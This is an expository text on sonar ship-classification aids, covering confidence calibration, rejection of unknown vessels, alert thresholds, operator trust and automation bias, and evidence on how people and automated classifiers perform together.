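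Deep networks tend to be overconfident. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this by combining several classifiers. Temperature scaling is a simpler remedy. It divides every score by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax, and engineers choose the temperature that best fits a separate set of labelled recordings. With a temperature of 2, the earlier scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 84%, 11% and 4% to 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, so temperature scaling doesn't correct wrong labels, but it makes the percentages better match how often the labels are right.

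Whale researchers already use classifiers that can leave a hydrophone recording unlabelled. *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales* (2026) describes a classifier for five ecotypes, or distinct populations, of killer whale. After temperature scaling, the classifier reports a call as "Unassigned" if the highest probability falls below a threshold. The developers chose the threshold that best separated calls to which annotators had assigned an ecotype from calls to which they had not. A ship classifier could use the same method. *VI-PANN* (2024) checks the uncertainty estimates of general audio classifiers by discarding the most uncertain predictions, which should raise accuracy on the rest if the estimates are good. It also runs the classifiers on ShipsEar, a Spanish collection of ship noise, to see how their uncertainty changes on sounds unlike their training data.

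There is little evidence on how well ship classifiers are calibrated. Hashemi et al. and Soti et al. evaluate theirs by accuracy and F1, which don't measure calibration. Elsborg et al. say that safety-critical uses such as port security require calibrated confidence so that people can review doubtful detections, but they leave calibration for future work.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. The whole UniqueShip collection contains about 1,140 hours of tug recordings and fewer than 47 hours of tanker recordings. Software calibrated on equal amounts of each would tend to overestimate the probability that a ship in that strait is a tanker.

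### Saying "none of these"

A network's confidence does not reliably show whether a type of vessel is familiar to it. The network may have low confidence when classifying an ordinary tanker that sounds like a cargo ship, and it may label a type of vessel absent from its training data with 95% confidence. Open-set recognition lets the network reject a sound as belonging to none of the known classes.

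To reject unfamiliar sounds, Hu and colleagues use networks that reduce each clip to a long list of numbers. The software calculates how far that list is from those of the training clips, and rejects the clip if the distance exceeds a threshold that changes with recent conditions. To test this, they trained the networks on three of DeepShip's four ship types and used the fourth as the unknown, repeating the process for each type. They also included pure background noise in the test, which the software should reject too.

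The system rejected 61% of the unknown clips, compared with 18% for a simpler method with a fixed threshold. It also wrongly rejected 32% of clips from known types, compared with 14%, so part of the improvement comes from rejecting more clips of every kind. A second measure, which doesn't depend on the threshold, tests whether the system scores an unknown clip as less familiar than a clip of a known type. It did so 98% of the time when the unknown clip was background noise, but only 67% of the time when it came from an unknown type of ship. Chance would give 50%.

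Hu and colleagues matched recordings to ships' names and found that about three quarters of the matched test recordings came from ships that were also in the training set.

| Test clips | Rejected as unknown | Correct type, ignoring rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Known type, ship heard in training | 30% | 87.9% |
| Known type, new ship | 45% | 65.1% |
| Unknown type | 58% | – |

The system rejects a new cargo ship as "unknown" nearly as often as it rejects a vessel of a type it was not trained on. Hu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent detection of unknown types is detection of unfamiliar ships. For the operator, an "unknown" label is a reason to listen more carefully but very weak evidence that the contact is unusual. The absence of that label is not much reassurance either, because the system failed to reject 42% of clips from unknown types.

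### Language models that state the evidence

A label and a percentage give an operator little to check. Some researchers therefore want a language model to describe what is in the sound before it names a ship.

General-purpose models classify passive sonar poorly. Sun and colleagues tested nine models that accept both audio and text, without any extra training, on 2,600 simulated clips in 13 classes of sonar pulse, underwater communication signal and vessel noise. The models named the right class for between 2.0% and 13.1% of clips, compared with 7.7% for random guessing. Some of the failures were answers in the wrong format. When Sun and colleagues compared these results with answers to the same questions given silence, the sound improved no model's accuracy at naming the class by more than about 4.7 percentage points, so a fluent answer from such a model may depend very little on the recording.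 One model gained 29.5 points on the easier question of whether the source was transmitting deliberately or just making noise, but only 2.3 on naming the exact class.

*From Signals to Evidence* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that joins a small language model to an audio network first trained to measure shaft rate, blade rate and machinery tones. The system reports these measurements, then gives a ship type or "unknown". In one example, it reports a steady shaft rate of 1.67 hertz, a blade rate of 6.69 hertz and machinery tones near 75 and 165 hertz, and concludes that the vessel is a cargo ship. An operator could look for a line at each of these frequencies on the display.

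The system named the type correctly for 97.4% of clips at moderate noise levels and 86.1% in heavy noise. No simulated ship appeared in both the training and test data. To test whether the written evidence mattered, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with false values and left the sound unchanged. Accuracy fell substantially, most of all when they changed the machinery tones. The label therefore depends at least partly on the stated evidence, which is not true of many explanations of neural networks.

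But every ship in the experiment came from a simulator, which made the task easier than it is at sea. The simulator gave each ship two machinery tones, and the higher tone alone was nearly enough to identify the ship's type, because the ranges share at most an endpoint: 115–145 hertz for fishing vessels, 145–175 for cargo ships, 175–205 for passenger ships and 220–250 for motorboats. The "unknown" vessels were not entirely unfamiliar either, because the training data included similar ones with that label. Zhang and colleagues list real recordings and calibrated confidence for each measurement as next steps. Until that work is done, the method is a promising way to give operators something to check, and whether its explanations improve their decisions is a separate question.

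### What to check before relying on a classifier

An accuracy figure is of little use if any ship appears in both the training and test sets, so the first thing to ask a supplier for is a list of the ships in each. The list can also hide duplicates. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi, 2026), which covers the harder task of recognising individual ships, reports that the same passage appeared under several recording numbers in one public collection. Removing the duplicates cut the apparent success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points, to one in four. The number of ships matters more than the number of clips. UniqueShip's main experiments use thousands of passenger-ship clips, but these come from only 112 ships, so each test set contains about eleven passenger ships.

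Testing a classifier on new ships recorded at the same hydrophone doesn't show how well it will work at a new site. When Hu and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier trained on the Canadian recordings on Spanish ones, it got 46.9% of known types right. Their own system, which adjusts to local conditions, got 74.8%. Tyagi tested software on individual ships rather than types. On a hydrophone network new to the software, it did no better than chance with seven unfamiliar ships, even after further training on 90 other ships from that network. Seven ships is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to collect some labelled recordings wherever the aid will be used.

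Tests should play those local recordings in their original order. Some classifiers retune themselves using the latest batch of clips, and at sea sixteen clips in a row often come from one ship. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of such classifiers fell from about 72% on shuffled clips to 42% on clips in their original order.

Testers can use the same recordings to measure calibration, provided that engineers have not already used them to set the temperature. To measure rejection, the tester should hold back at least one whole ship type from training, then ask how many unknowns the system rejects and how many new ships of known types it rejects by mistake. Both figures are needed because a system can score well on either one by doing badly on the other.

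Finally, an evaluation should report accuracy for each class. UniqueShip's 66.5% accuracy includes background noise, which is fairly easy to recognise, and accuracy on the ships alone is about 62%. Accuracy is lowest for tankers, and the most common confusion is between tankers and cargo ships. If the commander only needs to know that a large merchant ship is near, merging the two classes removes much of the error. If the difference matters, the operator should check every tanker or cargo ship label against the sound and the display.

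Even if the classifier scores well on the background class, the tester should count how often it labels a ship as background before anyone lets the software discard contacts that no operator has seen. A ship mislabelled this way may never appear on the operator's screen, whereas a tanker mislabelled as a cargo ship still appears and the operator may notice the mistake.

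## Turning classifier output into advice an operator can use

A classifier scores every contact, but an operator has time to look closely at only some of them. Someone has to decide how high a score must be before the aid interrupts the operator, and what the screen should show when it does. Changing either choice is easier than training a better network. The score threshold matters a great deal, because the same classifier can overwhelm its operator with false alerts or miss four vessels in ten, depending on where the threshold is set.

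### Setting the threshold

Suppose a commander wants to know about one kind of vessel, and the aid scores each contact by how much it sounds like that kind. Vessels of interest score higher on average than other ships, but the scores overlap, so any threshold will flag some harmless ships and miss some vessels of interest. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s for radar and soon applied to human perception, separates the quality of a detector from the choice of threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the gap between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. Raising it takes a better classifier or a quieter sea. Moving the threshold leaves sensitivity unchanged and reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

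If 10 of 1,000 contacts are of interest, the base rate (the share of all cases that are truly of interest) is 1%. A classifier with a d′ of 2.56 can flag 90% of the vessels of interest if it also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It then flags nine vessels of interest and 99 of the 990 harmless contacts, so only 8% of its alerts are correct. If an engineer raises the threshold until the false alarm rate is 1%, the false alerts drop to about 10 and 37% of all alerts are correct, but the classifier finds only about six of the ten vessels of interest.

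Which setting is better depends on what the errors cost. An alert is worth raising when silence would cost more on average:

P × cost of a miss > (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm

Here P is the probability that this particular contact is of interest. Bayes' rule ties it to the base rate, p. The odds P/(1 − P) equal the base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier such a score is from a vessel of interest than from a harmless one. Substituting and rearranging gives the rule that minimises the average cost:

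alert if likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 99 × 1/50, or 1.98. If the scores in both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread, this threshold gives about 85% hits and 6% false alarms. The table compares the three settings, with three minutes for the operator to check each alert. Its figures are averages, rounded after the calculation.

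| Threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct | Vessels missed | Total cost, in false alarms | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10% false alarms) | 9 | 99 | 8% | 1 | 149 | 5.4 hours |
| Best for a 50:1 cost ratio | 8.4 | 60 | 12% | 1.6 | 138 | 3.4 hours |
| High (1% false alarms) | 5.9 | 10 | 37% | 4.1 | 213 | 0.8 hours |

The best threshold is only slightly better than the low one when misses and false alarms are weighed together, and its main benefit is saving the operator two hours. Going from the high threshold to the best one adds about 53 checks and finds two and a half more vessels, or roughly one for each extra hour. Going from the best threshold to the low one takes another two hours and finds about half a vessel more. A commander who can't say whether a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms may find it easier to say whether finding one more vessel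 is worth an hour of the operator's time. The low threshold is the best choice only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the high one only if it is about seven times as bad, so anyone who picks a threshold by feel is also choosing how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

The weakest contact that triggers an alert, with a likelihood ratio of 1.98, has only a 2% chance of being of interest. This threshold is right when misses are so much worse than false alarms, even though the figure looks absurd on a screen. A network trained on equal numbers of harmless vessels and vessels of interest would display 66% for the same contact, because the base rate in its training data was one half. Engineers can correct the figure if they know the real base rate, but at sea they usually have to guess it. If 2% of contacts were of interest instead of 1%, the best likelihood-ratio threshold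 would fall by about half.

The formula also gives every false alarm the same weight, which is wrong once the operator runs out of time. If the thousand contacts arrive during a four-hour watch, nobody can do 5.4 hours of checking, and an alert that nobody opens is as bad as a miss. People also make more mistakes under this kind of load. In *Performance during a Task That Simulates Passive Sonar Operator Duties*, Peltier, Guillory and colleagues (2024) found that people detecting and classifying signals on a simulated sonar display made more errors when the signals were both numerous and at their weakest.

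### How false alarms and misses change the operator

People comply with an alerting aid when they act on an alert, and they rely on it when they leave a contact alone because no alert has come.

False alarms mostly reduce compliance. With the low threshold, an operator who dismissed every alert unread would be right 92% of the time, so it is fairly reasonable for operators to grow indifferent with experience. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with a simulated uncrewed aircraft in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts when the system raised many false ones.

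Misses mostly reduce reliance. An operator who has seen the aid miss an obvious contact goes back to watching the raw display, which takes time but provides a check on the aid. At sea, though, operators rarely learn of the misses, so an aid with a high threshold can look better than it is. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, cite evidence that false alarms sometimes do more damage than misses. Part of the reason could be that people notice more of the false alarms.

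Errors on easy cases do the most harm to trust. In another experiment that Smith and colleagues describe, an aid that missed 20% of targets and had a 40% false alarm rate lost people's trust when it failed on targets they could easily see, even though it was perfect on the difficult ones. By that logic, a sonar aid that labels the daily ferry "unknown" may lose an operator's trust sooner than one that confuses two faint merchant ships. But lower trust does not always mean worse detection. Luggage screeners found more threats when false alarms fell on objects that looked nothing like a threat, perhaps because these alarms were easy to dismiss and kept the screeners looking.

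Too much trust also causes errors. Automation bias, the habit of using a machine's suggestion instead of looking for other evidence, leads people to accept wrong advice, which specialists call misuse. Too little trust leads them to reject correct advice, known as disuse. Trust is calibrated when people rely on the machine about as much as its performance justifies. In visual search, people who have found one target also tend to stop looking for others. A display that circles one object can make them stop sooner, and people also give up sooner when targets are rare.

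### Four ways to present the same result

After correction for the base rate, the classifier might rate a contact as 55% likely to be a cargo ship, 42% likely to be a tanker and 3% likely to be the kind of vessel the commander cares about. The aid could present these probabilities in several ways.

| Form of advice | What the operator sees | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
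| Single label | "Cargo ship" | Reading at a glance | Hides the near-tie and the 3% |
| Ranked classes | Cargo ship 55%, tanker 42%, vessel of interest 3% | Showing the alternatives | Puts the possibility that matters most at the bottom |
| Graded alert | "Possible vessel of interest" | Putting urgent checks first | Depends on where one grade ends and the next begins |
| Abstention | "No label: please classify" | Sending unclear contacts to a person | Achieves little if the person cannot tell either |

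A single label is the easiest output to read, but it gives the operator the least basis for questioning it. A ranked list shows the alternatives but sorts them only by probability, while the operator must also weigh the harm each mistake would cause. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, any class with a probability above about 2% warrants an alert, yet many displays would leave a 3% class off the list. An aid that ranks classes therefore needs a separate alert for those that would be most harmful to miss.

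Graded alerts use two or more thresholds at once. In the worked example, the aid could mark contacts above the high threshold as "likely" and those between the best and high thresholds as "possible". The operator would then get about 16 "likely" alerts, of which 37% are correct, and 53 "possible" ones, of which 5% are correct. The "likely" alerts take 48 minutes to check and contain six of the ten vessels. If the operator checks these first and then runs out of time, the unchecked alerts are the ones least likely to be correct.

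It is less certain that people make good use of such grades. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half of them also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, having learned that these meant 90% and 60%. The confidence labels made no overall difference to accuracy. When the label read "somewhat", participants took longer and rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice. In signal detection terms, the label changed their threshold for accepting advice but not their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

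The same article discusses an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, which had a better result. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to follow it when it was wrong. The results probably differed because low confidence meant different things. In the icing study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so disagreeing with it was usually correct. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still worth following unless the person has something better to go on. A confidence label helps only if it changes what the operator ought to do, or leads the operator to evidence that can settle the matter. The article also suggests that confidence grades may help more when people have a second task and little time to check, as they did in the experiments that found graded alarms useful. Operators on a busy sonar watch face similar conditions.

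Spain and Bliss's study shows how easily such results can be misread. Their 41 students looked at a simulated radar image for one second, read an aid's confidence that it contained a target, and answered yes or no. With poor images, participants said "target" on 41% of the target-free trials when the aid was 25% confident and on 81% when it was 75% confident. They had good reason to say "target" on weaker evidence in the 75% trials, because the aid's confidence figures were accurate and targets were three times as common there. Spain and Bliss instead see a form of automation bias in the increase. The higher rate produced about five false alarms in each set of 24 high-confidence trials, compared with about seven in a low-confidence set, because only six of the high-confidence trials had no target.

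More worryingly, the same experiment found that the way the aid was described changed people's answers when they had the least evidence of their own. Some participants had read that the aid was an advanced system with superior test scores, and others that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid was 75% confident, participants answered "target" on about 20 of 24 trials if they had read that it was advanced, and on about 18 if they had read that it was obsolete. This is a reason to be careful about how a supplier's training material describes an aid.

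### When the aid should decline to answer

Abstention needs a threshold as well. Handing a contact to the operator is worthwhile if the expected cost of the aid's best label exceeds the cost of a check:

(1 − top probability) × cost of a wrong label > cost of a check

If a wrong label is ten times as bad as having the operator check a contact, and the operator is always right, the aid should hand over any contact whose top probability is below 90%. If the operator would be wrong about 30% of the contacts handed over, handing over also carries the expected harm of those errors, and the cut-off drops to 60%. Contacts that are difficult for the software are often faint or distorted, which makes them difficult for people too. Engineers who consider only the classifier's accuracy will therefore tend to set the cut-off too high, and the aid will hand over too many contacts.

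The right message also depends on why the classification is uncertain, and the word "uncertain" alone doesn't help the operator much. For the near-tie between cargo ship and tanker, the right message is "one of these two", and the operator can listen for differences between them. For an unfamiliar sound, the ranking itself is suspect, and showing it may do harm.

People also have trouble with middle categories. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, asked 35 participants, mostly students, to sort 30 vessels at a time by counting warning signs such as a silent identification transmitter. Up to two signs out of seven meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect. Even with this simple rule and no software involved, average accuracy was about 81%, and the errors clustered around "uncertain".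 Participants tended to choose the less threatening answer. In the three main scenarios, they identified only 60% to 75% of the suspect vessels, but they were right at least 93% of the time when they called a vessel suspect.

Schulze and colleagues collected these results as a baseline for an aid that will learn from experts' decisions and estimate its own reliability in each situation. If the aid hands over mainly borderline cases, people will get the category they do worst on. An operator who receives an "uncertain" contact should at least have a stated next step, such as listening for another five minutes or asking for a second sensor.

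### Giving reasons with the label

Designers often hope that operators will catch more mistakes if the aid explains its decisions. For sonar, the most relevant attempt is a display called VINAS (Visual, Intelligent Narrative of Autonomous Systems), which explains an automatic classifier's decision in terms a sonar analyst would use. *Feature perception in broadband sonar analysis* (2021) reports the interviews behind it. Sonar analysts and experienced sound engineers described what they heard and saw in hydrophone recordings, using the repertory grid, a technique that draws out the contrasts people use to tell things apart. The designers then built the display from the analysts' concepts.

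*Future human-system interaction techniques to influence perceived trust* (McCabe, 2024) reports two experiments testing VINAS, in which people classified contacts with the help of an automatic classifier. The display raised both performance and trust. That is encouraging, because most explanation research uses tasks very different from sonar. But overall performance can rise because people accept more of the correct labels or because they reject more of the wrong ones, and only rejecting wrong labels amounts to oversight.

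Another ship-watching task gave a less hopeful result. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 people recruited online each controlled a ship on a simplified radar screen. One of six other ships was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship or shadowed it by copying its moves. About a quarter of every ship's moves were random, so participants had to manoeuvre, watch which ship responded, and decide within 35 moves when they had seen enough. They did eight trials unaided, then 16 with an aid that, from the sixth move onwards, highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile. Half the participants also saw a line of text giving the reason, such as how many of its latest moves the ship had spent shadowing them.

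The aid was right 87% of the time. People who used it were right 75% of the time, compared with roughly half the time without it, and they needed about 16 moves instead of 20. They agreed with the aid on 87% of all trials and on 71% of the trials in which it was wrong. These averages imply that in every 100 trials people rejected about nine correct recommendations and four wrong ones. Patton and colleagues rightly conclude that participants were not following the aid blindly, but participants would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

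The line of text raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but had no measurable effect on accuracy. People agreed with wrong advice 74% of the time with the text and 68% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. One likely reason is that the text told people something they could already see. When they picked the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without the text. They may also have been too busy remembering earlier moves to use it. They paused to read the first message, but the text seems to have had little effect after that.

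The experiment with uncrewed vehicles also tested explanations, and they helped there. Bar charts showed how the software had scored each vehicle on travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered. If the software had overlooked a condition, the symbol for that condition was missing from the chart. With the charts, participants accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and reported less workload. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display contained evidence of the mistake. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that several earlier experiments found the same bias towards agreement.

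So a good explanation can make an aid more useful without making its user better at catching its mistakes. The charts saved participants some arithmetic, but a tidy display of reasoning may also discourage people from redoing it. This is a reason for the sonar aid to show measurements such as the blade rate, which the operator can check against the spectrogram, rather than a phrase like "strong match with cargo ship".

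### Tired operators and cautious officers

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers. Smith and colleagues tested 36 active-duty military personnel, all formally trained to search sonar images of the seabed for dangerous objects. Their job differs from listening for ships because the sonar produces pictures and the targets don't move, but both jobs involve rare targets, long shifts and imperfect software.

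Each participant stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched four sets of images, starting at about 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each set contained five objects of the main target type and five of other types. In three sessions, software drew a dashed circle around each suspected target, and the participant accepted or rejected it. The remaining session, either the first morning or the evening one, had no circles and served as the comparison.

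Alert participants found almost the same share of the main targets with the circles (79.4%) as without them (78.7%). Their searches took an average of 103 minutes with the circles and 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference is weak. Participants rejected about a fifth of the correct circles and accepted about a quarter of the false ones. Those proportions stayed much the same through the night, as did detection. The circles may not be the reason detection held steady, because nobody searched without them while tired, and the same research group had earlier found that trained operators kept up their performance through a night without any cueing.

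Participants' judgement of their own answers suffered more. By the last session, their average confidence in false alarms had risen from 2.11 to 2.46 out of 5, while their confidence in correct detections had not changed. This matters because commanders use confidence ratings to decide what to send to deal with an object. Trust in the software fell from 3.40 to 2.91 out of 7, although the software behaved in the same way throughout and participants kept accepting and rejecting its circles at similar rates. In the radar task, behaviour also stayed the same, even though trust rose. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for counting what people accept and reject.

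Those counts also show what happens when a person checks an aid's alerts. At the best threshold, the aid in the worked example raises 8.4 true and 60 false alerts. If the operator accepted true and false alerts at the rates that Smith and colleagues observed, they would pass on about seven true ones and 15 false ones. The share of correct reports would rise from 12% to about 31%, but the number of missed vessels would double from 1.6 to about 3.2. Because the operator applies a second threshold to the aid's alerts, an engineer who assumes that every true alert will get through will set the aid's threshold too high.

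Seafarers recognize several of these risks. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed people through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network about an assistant that recommends how to avoid collisions. About half of the 66 who completed the survey were captains or officers of the watch. Respondents viewed pictures of one clear traffic situation and one ambiguous one, first without the assistant's recommendation and then with it. The recommendation came with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

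Respondents trusted the assistant cautiously. They tended to disagree that it was deceptive or suspicious, and were neutral on whether it was dependable. Most said it had not changed what they intended to do. In their comments, they worried about faulty sensors, jammed satellite positioning and distraction, but above all that junior officers would never learn to judge traffic for themselves. One wrote that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself". Older and more experienced respondents were not clearly more sceptical.

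The survey is much more useful for learning what seafarers want and fear than for predicting how they would behave. The assistant in the pictures was never wrong, and respondents had mostly reached the expected answer before they saw its advice, so they had little reason to change their minds and no chance to accept a mistake. Another hundred people opened the survey but did not finish it. The participants who agreed with wrong advice 71% of the time were watching ships move and piecing together evidence as they went. The survey gave no such test to the officers who feel sure they would notice an error.

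### When the pair beats the better of the two

Wilson and colleagues warn against assuming that people and AI do better together, citing a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The review combined 370 results from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium). But it scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone, and 0.27 lower in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options.

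The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI alone, the pair did better than either, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI, by 0.54. One set of experiments found both results, using an AI that was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People sorting pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's advice. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with advice, which is less than the AI scored by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The radar task fits this pattern, since the aid did far better than unaided participants and the pair scored between the two.

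Across the studies in the 2024 review, neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference, which agrees with most of the individual experiments above. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. But this time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which would make sense if explanations mainly help people accept good advice. The analysis leaves out simple classifiers, so it applies to a sonar aid only indirectly.

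Comparing an operator and aid working together with whichever does better alone sets a demanding standard, and a partly artificial one, because nobody knows before the experiment which will do better. A pair that falls short of it may still need the operator, who may be there to take responsibility for the report or to handle contacts that no test included. But the split does show why a buyer needs to find out how operators and the aid each perform alone on the same recordings from the same waters. An aid that correctly names the type of a new ship about two times in three may be worse than an experienced analyst but much better than a trainee, and the analyst and the trainee would need different advice from it.

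The answer may also vary from contact to contact, so there is a case for dividing the work between the operator and the classifier instead of having both judge everything. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.22, but there were too few results to rule out chance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, though a comparison across different experiments can't show that the division caused them.

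The sonar aid could label loud merchant ships without approval for each one, while the operator classifies faint contacts before seeing any suggestion and checks a random sample of the rest. The time saved on routine ships would let the operator listen more closely to the faint contacts, which are the hardest to classify. This split makes sense only if tests show that the operator classifies those contacts more accurately than the aid.

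## Choosing how far automation should go

The sonar aid only advises, and an operator decides what to report. A designer could instead let the software send routine reports by itself, as the uncrewed vessel's software moves the rudder. Automating these later stages usually improves results while everything works and leaves the person with less to do. When the machine fails, though, the person may be slower to act or more likely to make a mistake. Researchers agree on why this might happen, but they disagree about whether it happens to trained crews doing realistic work.

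### Why the leftover tasks are hard

The classic explanation is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer can automate only the tasks that someone knows how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

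Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. Experienced plant operators can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct. An expert who has spent years watching the automatic controls may perform like a beginner. A remote supervisor who has not steered a ship for a year might overshoot a new heading and then be unable to tell whether a fault or their own steering caused the swing.

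The person also needs to know how the process behaves and what it is doing now. People learn how it behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. She also notes that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

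Watching the machine is harder than it sounds, because after about half an hour even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems instead, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge points out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the owner installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is odd to rely on that judgement to catch the computer's mistakes. Operators also get less practice as a system becomes more reliable, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

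This argument is based on known human weaknesses and supported by scattered studies, but it includes no estimate of how large the damage will be. Some of the damage is avoidable. Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She also wants automatic systems to fail obviously. An autopilot that applies more and more rudder to compensate for a failing thruster can hide the fault until it has no rudder left, so it should warn the supervisor about the unusual rudder angle long before then.

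### The trade-off across 18 experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare the trade-off to felling trees, which fall harder the higher they are. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by three of them and another colleague. It combines 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, on tasks such as air traffic control and running a simulated plant. Most participants were students.

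Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment, placing one above another only if the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if an outcome rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
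|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance on the same task after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lighter, but narrowly short of significance |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |

Results varied a good deal around the averages. Two of the 12 experiments on workload found that more automation made the work feel harder, and four found no difference. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

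Performance after a failure worsened most consistently when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This is possibly because people who choose each action have to work out what is going on, and they still know it when the automation fails. If so, the sonar aid is fairly safe while it only labels ships, and the vessel that selects its own turns is riskier.

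The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because it seems to rest on only two of the six experiments; the others did not measure recovery. It is also based on ranks, which don't distinguish a two-second delay in recovery from a two-minute one. The meta-analysis is good evidence that the trade-off exists in the laboratory, but a poor guide to its size.

A flying task gave a similar result for one division of work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), partial automation found and identified the target but left weapon release to the pilot. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. The paper concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release because people perform better that way, a reason separate from the ethical one.

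### Recovering from missed conflicts

A more recent experiment does measure how much longer recovery takes. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 university students act as air traffic controllers in three half-hour simulations. Their main job was to spot conflicts, pairs of aircraft that would pass within five nautical miles of each other with less than 1,000 feet of vertical separation. They also accepted aircraft into their sector and handed them off.

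Half the students had a lower degree of automation. It highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and the student decided which pairs to separate. The other half had a higher degree of automation, which found the conflicts and resolved them by ordering one aircraft to climb. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six without warning, so the student had to notice and resolve those.

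Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the software missed, but they resolved about as many. The extra automation therefore slowed them without clearly making them less accurate. They also raised fewer false alarms about safe pairs and trusted the software more. Their workload was slightly lower, but the difference could have been chance.

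Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement, each from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues then checked whether the ratings from the few minutes before a miss predicted how well the student dealt with it. The table shows how the odds of resolving a missed conflict changed when a rating was one point above that student's average.

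| Rating one point higher | Both groups together | Lower degree | Higher degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Odds divided by 1.75 | Divided by 2.02 | Divided by 1.51 |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.40 | Divided by 1.71 | No clear effect |
| Trust | Multiplied by 1.36 | Multiplied by 1.54 | No clear effect |

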